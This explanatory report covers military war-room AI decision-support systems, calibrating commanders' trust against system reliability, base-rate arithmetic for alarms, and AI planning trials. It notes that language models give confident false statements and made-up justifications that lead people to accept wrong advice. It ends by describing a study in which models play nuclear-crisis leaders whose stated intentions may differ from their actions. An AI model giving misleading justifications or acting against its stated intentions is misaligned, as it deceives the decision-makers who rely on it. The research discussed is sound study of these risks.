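# Military trust in AI during crisis escalation, and the risk of misplaced confidence in war-room systems

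## What are war-room AI systems, and what does it mean to trust one?

War-room AI systems are computer programs that help senior commanders and political leaders understand a military situation and decide how to respond. Most are decision-support systems, which give people assessments, forecasts or recommended options but leave the decision to them. Such a system may count vehicles in satellite images, forecast an adversary's next move or draft plans for a general. Autonomous weapons, which have drawn most of the public argument about military AI, are different because they select and attack targets themselves. Mistakes by a decision-support system could do the most harm at the strategic level, where political leaders and the most senior commanders make decisions about deterrence, escalation, and starting or ending a war. How far they should trust the software depends first of all on which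 task it is doing.

### Four jobs, and which of them are in use

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) sorted the uses proposed by mostly American companies and officials into awareness, planning and prediction, and found that single products often span all three (*Not Oracles of the Battlefield*). For a headquarters or cabinet in a crisis, it is more useful to distinguish four tasks: warning of attack, estimating an adversary's intentions, generating courses of action, and summarizing or drafting. A vendor may sell all four in one product, but success at one task is weak evidence of success at another.

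Warning of attack means spotting an adversary's preparations early enough to respond. Systems that handle the lower layers of this job are in daily use, and the main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in images from aircraft and satellites, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS* (2025) describes a single map-based display on top of a shared data platform, with tools for managing sensors, weapons and command. By March 2026 every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations for a region or function) was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration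 With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, linked the rise partly to the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

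Forecasting a war is a different task from finding vehicles. Probasco and colleagues list early warning of war preparations among the proposed uses of AI, and they want extra scrutiny for any forecast that does not rest on well-understood physical laws. Companies sell such forecasts, and Leidos, a contractor in their sample, advertised a system that predicts political instability up to five years ahead.

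Estimating intentions means working out why the adversary is doing what the sensors show. There is little public evidence that software does this in operations. The closest entry on the official American project list is Project Grant, which the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) describes as moving deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The description doesn't make clear whether the software estimates an opponent's intentions or only tracks its reactions. It seems safest to treat this use of software as experimental.

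A course of action is one of several military plans that a staff puts before a commander. The evidence on AI tools that draft these plans comes from both trials and early fielding. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI tool built courses of action in less than a minute and scored 97 percent for viability. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. But the vendor had cleaned and standardized the data before the software received the problem, and one operator called the result an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK 'as lethal as ever,' says C3BM leader* (2025) presents the event as a sprint to design software for the "match effectors" function, roughly the pairing of targets with weapons or units. "Viable" meant that a plan fitted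 limits such as fuel and available forces, so a viable plan could still provoke the war it was meant to prevent.

The Pentagon has since gone further with Agent Network, which it unveiled on June 25, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own. It also promises testing and operational evaluation throughout development and fielding, so Agent Network is best described as launched but still under test. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) noted continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

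Summarizing and drafting are the most widespread of the jobs and attract the least attention. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 1.7 million users by then, in a workforce of about three million. The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning and policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to use AI every day and that "it should be your teammate" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). A policy paper shortened by a chatbot may end up in the war room, even though nobody would call the chatbot a war-room system.

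Other countries are pursuing the same jobs for AI with less publicity. In Britain, the heads of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote in their foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) that AI was "not new" to their organizations. Probasco and colleagues report that by 2024 China's People's Liberation Army had asked developers for decision-making software for battalion and company commands, which are far below the strategic level. NATO's science office had set up a team to study whether reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward, could support decisions.

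The boundary between advising and commanding may also move. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a platform for awareness and information-sharing is "fundamentally different" from one for command and control, and wondered which Maven would become. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). That is convenient for users, but it may leave staff with fewer separate places to notice an error.

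### From the sensor to the leader

Suppose a satellite photographs fuel trucks and bridging equipment leaving a garrison near a disputed border. In the British process that Hughes and colleagues describe, officials set a requirement, agencies collect material, analysts assess it, and a finished product goes to decision-makers. Agencies can use AI when they collect the material, and analysts can use it when they process the material. In both cases, the all-source analysts, who combine every kind of secret and open report into one judgment, are responsible for stating the AI's limits.

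The data may be skewed before any software processes it. Probasco and colleagues point out that some units report poorly, that a single sensor can flood the system with data from one area, and that an adversary may hide its forces or stage a deception. These problems won't necessarily lower the score that image-recognition software gives the trucks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software assigns a 90 percent probability to its identification of the trucks, and a second tool, assuming that identification is correct, puts the chance of an attack at 70 percent. The chance of an attack is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, plus the small chance that the identification is wrong and an attack happens anyway. A summary that reports only the 90 percent figure conveys more confidence than the evidence supports. Wording can also create unsupported confidence. Probasco and colleagues contrast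 a display that shows a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that shows how often unrest followed the same indicators in the past. The second display lets a reader ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble this one.

Then a language model may condense a hundred reports into a page. It can drop a "possibly", or present one report that arrived through two channels as two sources that agree. Such models also produce confident-sounding false statements and made-up reasons for their recommendations. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

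Confidence in the assessment can justifiably rise when it reaches an analyst, who can check the trucks against an intercepted message or a diplomat's report. The decision-makers whom Hughes and colleagues studied were more willing to trust AI-derived findings when sources that did not depend on AI supported them. The analyst must then put the result into words, which loses some precision. On one standard scale, shown in slides from the National Academies, the American science advisory body, "likely" covers 55 to 80 percent, so judgments of 56 and 79 percent are both reported as "likely."

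In a military headquarters, the assessment also feeds into the running estimate, the judgment that each staff section keeps up to date on its part of the problem. Richards and Arrington expect AI to take over much of this intermediate work and allow smaller staffs, though they warn that cutting too many people makes a headquarters fragile. A smaller staff also poses a problem for trust, because fewer people remain who saw the original report and remember its caveats.

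An AI system's output may reach a leader as one sentence in a briefing, with no sign that software was involved. Hughes and colleagues recommended that Britain write guidance on when an assessment should disclose its use of AI, which implies that a minister in 2024 could not count on being told. The leader trusts the briefer and, indirectly, a chain of people and programs that the leader has never examined. Even if everyone and everything in that chain performs perfectly, the leader can still misinterpret the result. Probasco and colleagues recall King Croesus of Lydia, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was correctly told that he would destroy a great empire, but did not realize that the empire would be his own.

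### Trust, reliance and the ways they fail

Some scholars deny that anyone can trust a machine, because classical accounts of trust require a belief in the other party's goodwill as well as its competence, and software has no goodwill. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defense institute RUSI, report this objection but still use the word "trust" to mean positive expectations of a system's performance, without assuming it has motives. They also note that most definitions involve vulnerability, since trust makes no sense where nothing is at risk. Llinas (2025), in *Humans and AI Based Communication and Reasoning in Complex Adversarial Domains*, similarly refers to a willing exposure to risk. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives the most influential definition in automation research: trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their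 goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

In a war room, trusting a system means expecting it to perform as needed when one is exposed to the consequences of its errors. An analyst who runs a forecasting tool on last year's data has little to lose if the tool is wrong, but a minister who delays mobilization because of its forecast has a great deal to lose, as does the country.

Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, however much they say they trust it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance especially when a system is too complex, or events too unexpected, to understand fully, as is normal for a cabinet in a crisis. But reliance doesn't always match trust. An officer may say the software is useless and still choose its top option when only four minutes remain. Lee and See also acknowledge that reliance comes in degrees. A commander might adopt a forecast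 outright, weigh it with other evidence, or recheck the imagery because of it.

Reliability, by contrast, is a property of the system. It is how often the system is right on a stated task under stated conditions, so "Maven is reliable" means little unless both are specified. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. Before Lee and See wrote, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had named the corresponding failures of reliance in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation where one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it, and these decisions may lead an operator to misuse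 or disuse the system.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A watch officer commits the first if the software wrongly reports that missile units are preparing to fire and the officer passes the alarm upward without checking it. Setting aside an embassy's report of fuel trucks on the move because the software raised no alert would be an error of omission. Errors of omission may be harder to catch in a crisis, since there is no alert for anyone to question.

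Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. A general who overrules a poor forecasting tool is showing good judgment, and one who accepts correct advice is not biased. To diagnose either fault, an observer has to know how reliable both the machine and the human alternative were, which is seldom known for strategic decisions.

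### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly widens or intensifies a conflict because it expects to gain from it. It is inadvertent when a government acts deliberately but does not intend the escalation that results. For instance, a state might move air-defense batteries forward as a precaution, and its neighbor might see this as preparation for an attack and mobilize. Escalation is accidental when the government did not intend even the triggering act, as when a missile flies off course or a pilot fires without orders.

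Decision-support software leaves the order to a person, so its errors would mostly cause harm through actions that someone chose. The main risk is therefore inadvertent escalation, where a wrong estimate of the other side's intentions makes a precaution look harmless when the other side will find it threatening. Errors could also lead to deliberate escalation, if a leader knowingly goes to war because of a false forecast of easy victory. The software would usually contribute to accidents only indirectly, for example if a false warning puts nervous crews on alert.

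### Why decisions on war differ from targeting

Much of what armed forces know about military AI comes from targeting and image analysis, and a commander who has seen Maven identify vehicles correctly many times may well extend that trust to its estimate of why the vehicles moved. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) explains why this would be a mistake. It separates low-level tasks such as spotting a vehicle, which junior staff used to do, from medium-level tasks such as finding patterns in enemy movements, and from the high-level work of senior analysts, who set out scenarios and recommend what to do. The decision to resort to force draws on the high-level work, where the record is shortest because each war involves many decisions to use force but only one to begin the war. Each new war also tends to bring a new enemy, so data from earlier wars may mislead.

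Outcomes are also hard to score. When software labels an object as a tank, someone can usually check, though not always quickly. When it classifies troop movements as preparation for an attack and the government strikes first, nobody can observe what the troops would otherwise have done. Müller and colleagues call such an assessment nearly impossible to falsify. That is perhaps too sweeping for all strategic forecasts, since a prediction that troops will cross a border by Friday can be checked on Saturday if nobody has acted on it. But the forecasts that matter most are the ones leaders act on, and once they act, nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

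The adversary also adapts. Meteorologists have dense measurements and well-understood physics, yet Probasco and colleagues observe that they can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Unlike the weather, an opponent in a crisis conceals its most valuable capabilities and may change its plans once it learns what the other side is watching for. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, where some uncertainty remains however much data one collects. They contrast this with a Russian statement that AI could eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation. A leader who believed that statement would have no reason to ask how often the system had been wrong.

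## How can trust be compared with a system's reliability?

To compare trust with reliability, an evaluator has to measure both whether the system's stated confidence matches what happens and whether people follow the system when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on the other. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues corrected the probabilities given by a rain forecaster and a loan model, but people who saw the corrected probabilities reported no more trust than people who saw the originals.

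### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the weeks when no attack is coming. If the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 1,000 before any alarm, the chance after an alarm is about 9 percent, though an operator could easily assume it is 99 percent.

In 100,000 such weeks there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 weeks without an attack. So only 99 of its 1,098 alarms would be real.

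The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the base rate, which is how common an event is before considering any particular warning. People, including experts, often give it too little weight. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast-cancer screening. When 1 percent of the women screened have cancer and the test has 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, only about 7 percent of those who test positive have the disease. Physicians regularly mistake the 80 percent sensitivity for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

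The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds after a warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate (*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, 2025). Here the ratio is 99 and the starting odds are 1 to 999, so the alarm raises them to 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10.

A buyer should therefore care more about reducing false alarms than about gaining the last percentage point of detection. Perfect detection would raise the 9 percent only to 9.1 percent, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 50 percent. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of about 1 percent.

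The base rate, meaning the chance of attack before the alarm, matters just as much, and nobody can measure it well for war. If it were 1 in 100, the alarm would raise the chance of attack to 50 percent. If it were 1 in 10,000, the alarm would raise it to only 1 percent. Two staff officers could therefore agree completely on the system's reliability and still reach very different estimates of the chance of attack after an alarm.

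A second alarm can raise the probability far more than the first if the two systems' errors are independent. If the second system also has the same error rates, its alarm multiplies the odds by 99 again, to 9,801 to 999, or a probability of about 91 percent. The United States applies this logic to missile warning through "dual phenomenology," which requires two different information sources to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory launch. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* identifies the main sources as infrared satellites and radar. Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534 16 Missile EW and NC3* describes how Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, uses the rule to set the threat level of a possible missile event.

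If both systems use the same data, however, the second alarm may add almost nothing. A second program that reads the same satellite feed and repeats every alarm leaves the probability at 9 percent. One that confirms 99 percent of the real alarms but also half of the false ones raises it to only about 16 percent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) handles this in its mathematical model of warning by treating dependent sources as one.

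Using different sensors doesn't settle the matter either. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that a state preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to launch its missiles if attacked. A satellite and a radio intercept could both detect those preparations correctly, but an analyst would still be wrong to count them as two independent signs of aggression.

### Checking stated confidence against outcomes

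A system's confidence is calibrated if about 70 percent of the forecasts it makes at 70 percent confidence come true, and likewise at every other level. If the warning system's display labeled each alarm "99 percent confident", it would be badly calibrated as a forecast of attack, because 99 percent is the detection rate and only 9 percent of the alarms signal a real attack.

The usual check is a reliability diagram, which Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) describe in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. Statisticians use "reliability" here to mean calibration, which is narrower than how often a system is right. The evaluator groups past forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group against that probability. A calibrated system's points lie near the diagonal. The mislabeled alarms would sit far below it, with a stated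 probability of 99 percent and an observed frequency of 9 percent.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) includes a good calibration diagram for human judgment, the alternative to relying on a system. It draws on a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. The officials answered quickly, so the results show their intuitions rather than considered staff work. The results still matter when judging whether people trust a system too much or too little. If a system's 90 percent forecasts came true 70 percent of the time on the same questions, it would be overconfident but still better calibrated than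 the officials.

The Brier score condenses a forecasting record into one number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 to check weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 70 percent adds 0.09 to the sum if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers "50 percent" to every question scores 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

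Dimitriadis and colleagues split the score into three parts: miscalibration, discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events from non-events) and the inherent difficulty of the problem. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In the example, attacks come in one week out of 1,000, so a program that ignored all intelligence and gave a forecast of 0.1 percent every week would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Its Brier score would be about 0.0010. The warning system would score about 0.0009 if it reported 9 percent after an alarm and almost zero otherwise. When events are this rare, a system that catches nearly every attack can score barely better than one that catches none.

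### Checking what people do with the advice

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system explained only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured reliance through behavior and concludes that impressions such as trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

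The basic tool is a table with two rows and two columns:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

An evaluator needs both rows. Suppose a system gives three officers the same 100 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 80 are correct.

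| Officer | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| C | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |

Trust can appear well calibrated to a system's accuracy and still lead to poor decisions. Officer B follows an 80 percent accurate system 80 percent of the time but does worse than A, who follows it blindly, because B rejects good and bad advice at the same rate. C follows it as often as B and does better than the system alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally separates the loss from following a system too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. A person who misjudges the system's overall accuracy may only need to see its test record, while a person in B's position needs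 some way to spot errors.

An average score can hide how often people follow wrong advice, which is the error to worry about in a war room. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (38 percent of the time) than without them (40 percent).

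The evaluator also has to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. If a general already expected an attack and the software agrees, the decision to mobilize doesn't show whether the general relied on it. So von Felten and colleagues, following earlier work by Schemmer and others, asked people for a judgment before showing them the AI's advice, and counted only the cases where the two differed. They measured how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right rejected wrong advice. Military exercises could easily collect such data by having officers write down an estimate before they see the AI's advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests also artificially changing whether the AI's advice is better or worse than the human's own answer.

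Even a complete table can mislead if the evaluator fills it in by judging each decision on its outcome. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI, that is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the person's strategy by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time.

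I would judge trust in warnings by more than accuracy, because some errors do more harm than others. A commander who raises readiness after every alarm from the example system will find that no attack was coming about ten times out of eleven. Raising readiness each time could still be right, depending on how much harm the alerts did and how much a surprise attack would have done. Grading the commander by outcomes alone would ignore that comparison and show heavy over-reliance.

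### How likely must an attack be before a leader acts?

Let p be the probability of an attack. Let L_false be the extra loss from acting when no attack is coming, and L_miss the extra loss from failing to act when one is. Acting carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and holding back carries an expected loss of p × L_miss. Acting is the better choice once p × L_miss exceeds (1 − p) × L_false. Solving for the point where the two are equal gives the threshold:

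p* = L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

The probability of attack needed to justify an action depends only on the ratio of the losses from acting needlessly and missing an attack. If needlessly raising readiness would do a twentieth as much harm as missing an attack, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. A single alarm, which puts the probability at 9 percent, is enough. If the proposed action is a strike on the adversary's forces, and a mistaken strike would be ten times worse than a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or 90.9 percent. Two independent alarms fall just short, at 90.7 percent. The same output can therefore justify one action and not another, so whether to trust the system depends on the action being considered.

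That fifth of a percentage point is too small a margin to decide whether to start a war. If the base rate were 1 in 980 instead of 1 in 1,000, the two alarms would clear the threshold. The base rate and the losses are both guesses, but the arithmetic can show which guesses the decision depends on.

The formula can also be used to infer how someone weighs the two kinds of error from the risk at which they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a medical paper, gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a minister who won't raise readiness until an attack is more likely than not is treating a needless alert as no less harmful than being caught unprepared,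 a view few ministers would defend if asked.

A precaution with small downsides can make sense even when an attack is very unlikely. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the ten days before Pearl Harbor, when American listening stations had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers. The model used the radio silence as evidence to update the carriers' likely position every twelve hours. It gave Manila Bay a much higher chance of attack than Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, and even on December 6, 1941, it put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5 percent. Yet it recommended an alert for Oahu on December 2, five days before the attack, because Blum and Paté-Cornell had set the downsides of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a successful surprise attack. They chose these values with hindsight and acknowledge that almost no evidence shows that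 American commanders shared them. The case therefore doesn't prove that the commanders of 1941 blundered, but it does show that a low probability alone is a bad reason to withhold a warning.

The formula assumes that acting leaves the chance of attack unchanged, but in a crisis an adversary may see higher readiness as preparation for war. A careful user would include that danger in L_false. If doing so raised the harm of a needless alert from a twentieth of the harm of a miss to a fifth, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent, and one alarm would no longer be enough to justify acting.

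The harm from each kind of error should also affect how an evaluator ranks systems. If the evaluator treats the example system's alarms as yes-or-no predictions, the system gets a Brier score of 0.01, while one that never warns gets 0.001, which is ten times better. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, found the same problem in medicine. When a disease was uncommon but dangerous and easy to treat, a test that missed half the cases got a better Brier score than one that missed a twentieth. They recommend net benefit instead, which counts true alarms and subtracts false ones, weighting each false alarm by p*/(1 − p*).

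In 100,000 weeks, the example system gives 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. If its alarms are used to raise readiness, each false alarm counts as a twentieth of a missed attack, so the net benefit is 99 − 50, equivalent to avoiding about 49 missed attacks. If they are used to launch a strike, each false alarm counts as ten missed attacks, so the net benefit is 99 − 9,990, a loss equivalent to almost 10,000 missed attacks. A single approval of the system "for operational use" would cover both uses.

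### What a clean test record can show

These calculations all treated the 1 percent error rates as known, but someone has to estimate them from trials, and a system that makes no errors in its trials can still make them later. If a system's true error rate is e, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for e gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says the rule works for samples larger than about 30, and warns readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the errors.

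Three hundred trials without an error show only that a system's error rate is probably below about 1 percent. Suppose the warning system ran for 300 quiet weeks, almost six years, without a false alarm. Its false-alarm rate could still be 1 percent, in which case an alarm means a 9 percent chance of attack, or 0.1 percent, in which case it means a 50 percent chance. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 weeks without a false alarm, or nearly 58 years. The system's rate of missed attacks would still be unknown, because it can only be tested with attacks.

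Simulations and archived data can speed up testing, but the trials have to be independent. Three hundred images from one exercise, with the same vehicles in the same weather, may provide only as much evidence as a few independent trials.

Crises provide very few cases for scoring forecasts. Wars are rare, and *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* points out that officials seldom put explicit numbers on their judgments and that the most important judgments are often classified. If a general gives a 70 percent chance of victory and loses, the estimate may have been bad or the general may have been unlucky, and only a long series of 70 percent forecasts could separate the two. Even moderate samples can give unstable results. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and found that sorting them into nine, ten or eleven groups produced drastically different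 reliability diagrams. They offer a more stable method of grouping, but no method can make up for the shortage of wars. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that there are no data on which indicators of a preemptive nuclear attack would be reliable.

Crises also differ from the conditions in which people test these systems. Peacetime error rates are measured when the adversary's forces are mostly in barracks. In a crisis, the adversary disperses aircraft, calls up reservists and moves fuel, perhaps purely for defense, and any of these can set off alarms. If, for example, the base rate of attack rises tenfold to 1 in 100 and the false-alarm rate also rises tenfold to 10 percent, an alarm still means a 9 percent chance of attack, as it did in peacetime. A commander who used the higher base rate but kept the peacetime false-alarm rate would put the chance at 50 percent.

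Data about users have the same weakness. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and about a third of the studies used a simulated AI. How a crowd worker responds to advice on a low-stakes task is weak evidence of how a defense minister would respond in a crisis.

### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Some researchers think that matching trust to reliability is the wrong goal. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust suits "small-world" problems, where people can list the possible states, options and consequences. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable. In their example, a hiker reaches a foggy fork in the trail with a storm coming and asks an AI tool which path is shorter. The tool answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips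 on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust was perfectly calibrated to the tool's accuracy, but the hiker had mistakenly considered only distance when choosing a path.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust to a system's reliability rests on three faulty assumptions. The first is that there is a correct answer against which to judge the advice, but large-world decisions often have none. The second is that the standard for judging the advice is stable, but an AI system may change its user's beliefs and goals. The third is that the decision is fixed, so the user only decides whether to accept the output. Benk and Sokol would rather have people and AI tools contest and negotiate the uncertainty together, including which goals and options belong in the decision.

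This describes a cabinet in a crisis fairly well. A system might give a calibrated 30 percent chance that the adversary will attack within three days and present two options, to strike or to wait. Deciding whether to accept that figure would be a poor use of the cabinet's time if it would do better to telephone the other capital, or if the adversary were mobilizing only because the cabinet's own forces had. The objection also applies to the threshold p*, which comes from expected utility theory. Leonard Savage, a founder of that theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply it to large-world problems.

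One reply is that calibration only needs a better definition, such as the one from Guo and colleagues, which compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows the payoffs. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has settled what the decision is. I think they are right about that, because no payoff table for a war is complete.

But Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is valuable for well-specified problems, and a war room has many of these. For example, there is a correct answer to whether the objects in an image are fuel trucks or whether a missile has left its silo. Contesting an estimate also takes time, which missile warning may not allow, and requires some idea of where the system tends to fail. Without a record of past errors, staff wouldn't know which of a hundred outputs to contest first.

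The two aims therefore apply to different parts of the same briefing. Where a system's performance on a task has been scored, commanders can base their trust on that record. Estimates of an adversary's intentions usually have no such record, so commanders have no measured reliability to match their trust to. They should then treat the system's "70 percent" as one analyst's opinion, ask what it assumes and leaves out, and not put it into the threshold formula as if it were a measured frequency.

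## How reliable is AI advice in a crisis?

AI tools can build workable military plans quickly when people have prepared the data for them, but researchers have not yet shown that AI advice on escalation is sound. In tests using simulated crises, language models' advice has changed with the wording of the question, with the goal in the instructions, and sometimes when researchers repeated the same question. Most of these tests measure how forceful or consistent the advice is, because a simulated crisis has no correct answer to grade it against.

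### The Nellis planning sprints

AI's best result still comes from the U.S. Air Force's September 2025 sprint at Nellis, where the leading tool scored 97 percent for viability and human planners scored 48 percent. Six industry teams and one Air Force team took part, according to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The 97 percent score is for only one vendor, which had prepared its data beforehand, and Henley gives no score for the other tools. Richards and Arrington add that the sprint lasted only two weeks.

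The human score also needs careful interpretation, because an experienced joint staff might well have scored above 48 percent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organizers had deliberately pushed the operators outside their normal training. The operators had one hour for problems spanning air, sea, space and electronic warfare, though most knew mainly air operations. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The operators also worked on unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing material under time pressure.

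Crises are also unfamiliar and rushed, however, so the comparison has some value. Ohlund observed that people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing while the best tools retained all of it. That advantage should carry over to a real headquarters, though the data there probably wouldn't be as clean. People also had to add the weather by hand, and building courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

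Breaking Defense (2025) reported on an earlier sprint in which AI tools produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, though some of the plans would not have worked. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as people, and two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 percent of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 percent. Such a score applies to one version of one tool and can change with the next update. The volume of solutions also makes them hard to check. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and if 70 percent were valid, someone would have to find the 90 that were not.

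Even a perfect viability score would not predict how an adversary would respond to the plan. Researchers have studied such responses mostly by having language models play out crises.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor at King's College London, had the language models Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One fictional state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of alliance credibility, a race for minerals and a threat to the regime's survival.

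In each turn, the model first assessed the situation, including the opponent's credibility and its own forecasting skill. It then predicted the opponent's next action and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved simultaneously.

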